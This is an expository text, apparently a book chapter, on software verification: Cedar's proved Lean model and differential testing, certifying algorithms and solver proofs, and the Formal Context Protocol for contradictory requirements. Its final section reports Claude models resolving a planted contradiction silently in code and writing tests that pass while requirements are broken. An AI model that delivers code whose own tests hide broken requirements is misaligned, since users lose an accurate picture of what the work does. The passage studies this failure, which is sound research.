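Some components are important enough to write in two versions, one for proofs and one for use. Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. In a to-do list application, one Cedar policy might permit users to do anything with lists they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

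Cedar's developers wrote a model of its core in about 1,700 lines of Lean and proved seven properties of it (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, *How We Built Cedar*, 2024). They proved, for example, that a "forbid" policy that applies always overrides any "permit" policy, that the order of the policies never matters, and that a policy accepted by Cedar's validator never causes a type error. The production version is nearly 16,000 lines of Rust, with optimisations, detailed error messages and a parser that the model lacks. The developers considered proving the Rust code correct, but judged the tools of the time too limited.

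They use differential testing to connect the two versions. A generator produces policies, data and requests, and each test compares the two versions' decisions. If the decisions match, the Rust code's decision on that input satisfies the proved rules. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), by April 2026 the team was running about 100 million of these tests every night and released a version only if the model, proofs and tests were up to date.

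Proofs and tests found different bugs:

| Method | What it examined | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Lean model of the validator | 4 |
| Differential testing | Decisions on requests | 6 |
| Differential testing | Validator | 4 |
| Property-based testing | Rust parser and formatter | 8 |
| Property-based testing | Rust validator | 3 |

One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random tests missed it because they were extremely unlikely to generate one. However, no proof about the model could have revealed that the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses. Differential testing found that bug and also exposed a fault in the model, which rejected the valid address "::". In another case, the model and the Rust code measured the length of a text in different units, and the developers removed that feature because they decided it would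 confuse users.

Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed, including the endless loop. Three required inputs that the generators never happened to produce, three required malformed policies or schemas, which the generators were not built to produce, and three were in functions that no test called. One generator also produced many trivial policy conditions. In a typical run, 35.5 per cent were simply "true" or "false", so the team added another generator that reduced the share to 9.7 per cent.

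The rule of three does not apply to the nightly tests, because the generators favour inputs that run new parts of the code over the inputs Cedar's users typically send.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how Amazon extended the method to tools that answer questions about policies, such as whether a set of policies denies every request. The tools translate the policies into a formula for a solver. The proofs exposed subtle mistakes in this translation. They took 505 hours of work, compared with 158 for the models, and they assume that the solver is correct.

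### Checking each answer

If a solver proves each of its answers, users can check the proofs instead of trusting the solver. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns every output with a certificate, which is an easily checked proof that the output is correct. The user, or a separate program, accepts the output only if the certificate passes the check.

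Mehlhorn, in slides also called *Certifying Algorithms*, gives an example that amounts to deciding whether people can be divided into two teams with no two rivals on the same team. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also outputs the two teams, and the checker confirms that each pair of rivals is separated. If the answer is no, the program outputs an odd circle of rivals, such as Ann, Bob and Carl, who are all rivals of each other. The teams would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible with an odd number of people.

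Suppose a bug makes the program answer yes for Ann, Bob and Carl. Any split into two teams will put two of them together, so the checker will reject the answer. If the program wrongly answers no for another group, it cannot produce an odd circle, because none exists. A correct checker therefore rejects every wrong answer, even if nobody tested the program.

The program and its checker together are therefore partially correct, provided the checker is right. Establishing that is easier than establishing that the program is right, because a checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks. Testers then only need to learn how often the pair returns no answer, which they can estimate from a random sample of real inputs.

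Checking an answer takes less work than computing it when a certificate saves the checker a search. For example, 100 people can be divided into three teams in 3<sup>100</sup> ways, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Finding a good division can be very hard, but checking one only requires looking at each pair of rivals. A claim that no good division exists is harder to check, because its proof must rule out every division and may be enormous. A certificate saves no work for the leap-year function, because checking the answer means calculating it again.

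An ordinary proof checker needs time at least proportional to the length of the proof. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a verifier that instead exchanges messages with the solver and needs time proportional only to the size of the original formula. The solver has to do more work, and the verifier in the current implementation accepts one of the solver's claims about the form of the proof without checking it.

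The main tracks of the annual SAT solver competition have required proofs for several years, as *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) notes. Proofs can be useful even when checking them is slow. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) applied them to optimisation problems, where a solver must show that no better solution exists. Writing the proofs added a median of 10.7 per cent to the running time, but checking them took nearly six times as long as solving the problems. The proofs exposed nine cases in which the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported that it had found the best solution, and four wrong results from an exact version of the solver SCIP.

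A certificate, like a proof, covers only the problem as stated. *RPX* (2026), for example, certifies changes that AI agents make to the mathematical model of an optimisation problem, but it does not certify that the model matches the user's request.

### Seven rules for a checkout

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking the request as well as the code. In its main example, a store wants a function that calculates the price of an order from the subtotal, a coupon and the customer's membership. The request has seven rules in plain English, including these two:

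- Shipping is free from $50.
- Adding items to the cart must never lower the amount charged.

Shipping below $50 costs $4.99. In cents, and without any discounts, the rules require:

> charge(4999) = 4999 + 499 = 5498
>
> charge(5000) = 5000
>
> charge(5000) ≥ charge(4999)

The last line is false because adding a one-cent item to a $49.99 cart lowers the charge by $4.98. No function can satisfy all seven rules, so more testing could not have produced a correct one.

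To find such conflicts, language models working separately translate each rule into a formal property. Ordinary software then collects the numbers in the rules, such as 5,000 cents, and their neighbours. For each pair of neighbouring inputs, it uses a solver to check whether any two outputs could satisfy all the properties. Here the solver found no such outputs for 4,999 and 5,000, and the software named the conflicting rules. The search took 17 to 65 seconds and needed no code.

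Shashank also gave the request to three Claude models. Each detected the conflict, worked around it in its own way, and wrote tests that its code passed.

| Model | Tests passed | What its code does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 134 | Charges $4.98 for shipping on a $50.00 cart | Shipping |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 196 | Lets the charge fall from $54.98 to $50.00 | No lower charge |
| Opus 5.5 | 745 | Charges 2 cents for shipping on a $49.98 cart | Shipping |

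Across ten such tasks, the models' code broke 33 requirements, and their own tests caught none of the violations. This is weak evidence of how often such tests miss ordinary mistakes, because Shashank had planted a contradiction in every request, so any code would have broken some requirement. The models also mentioned the contradiction in 25 of their 30 summaries, so a developer who read the summaries would usually have known about it.

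The protocol wrongly accepted three of the violations, all in a task about gift cards. The request set a limit of $500 but left it unclear whether a $5 bonus counted towards a payment that would exceed the limit. Both formal translations and all three programs counted the bonus, which was not the intended reading. Comparing translations can expose a misreading only if the translations differ. Adding a translation deliberately based on the other reading removed the three errors.

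The protocol tests the code on up to several million inputs, chosen around the numbers and conditions in the request. On eight of the tasks, a solver then checked whether the test results held for every input, including results for deliberately faulty versions of the code. Of 1,535 requirements that had passed the tests, the solver proved 1,517 and refuted seven, including one for a faulty card-number-hiding function that treated superscript digits as ordinary ones. It could prove the other 11 only for a limited number of calls, and four of those turned out to be false for longer sequences of calls.

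On short requests, telling a model to ask questions before coding may find as many problems as the protocol does. Shashank used 20 small programming tasks and three altered versions of each, which were ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. A model told to ask questions first did so for about 56 of the 60 altered versions and for one of the 20 originals. The protocol completed its review of 53 altered versions and raised a question backed by a solver for 34 of them. The protocol's advantage is that it can show the user a specific case where the answer to its question matters.

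For the checkout, it asks the store three questions: which rule should give way at $50, whether the $50 means the price before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. If the store allows the charge to drop at $50, Sonnet's code meets all the remaining requirements, but the code from Haiku and Opus still breaks the shipping rule.
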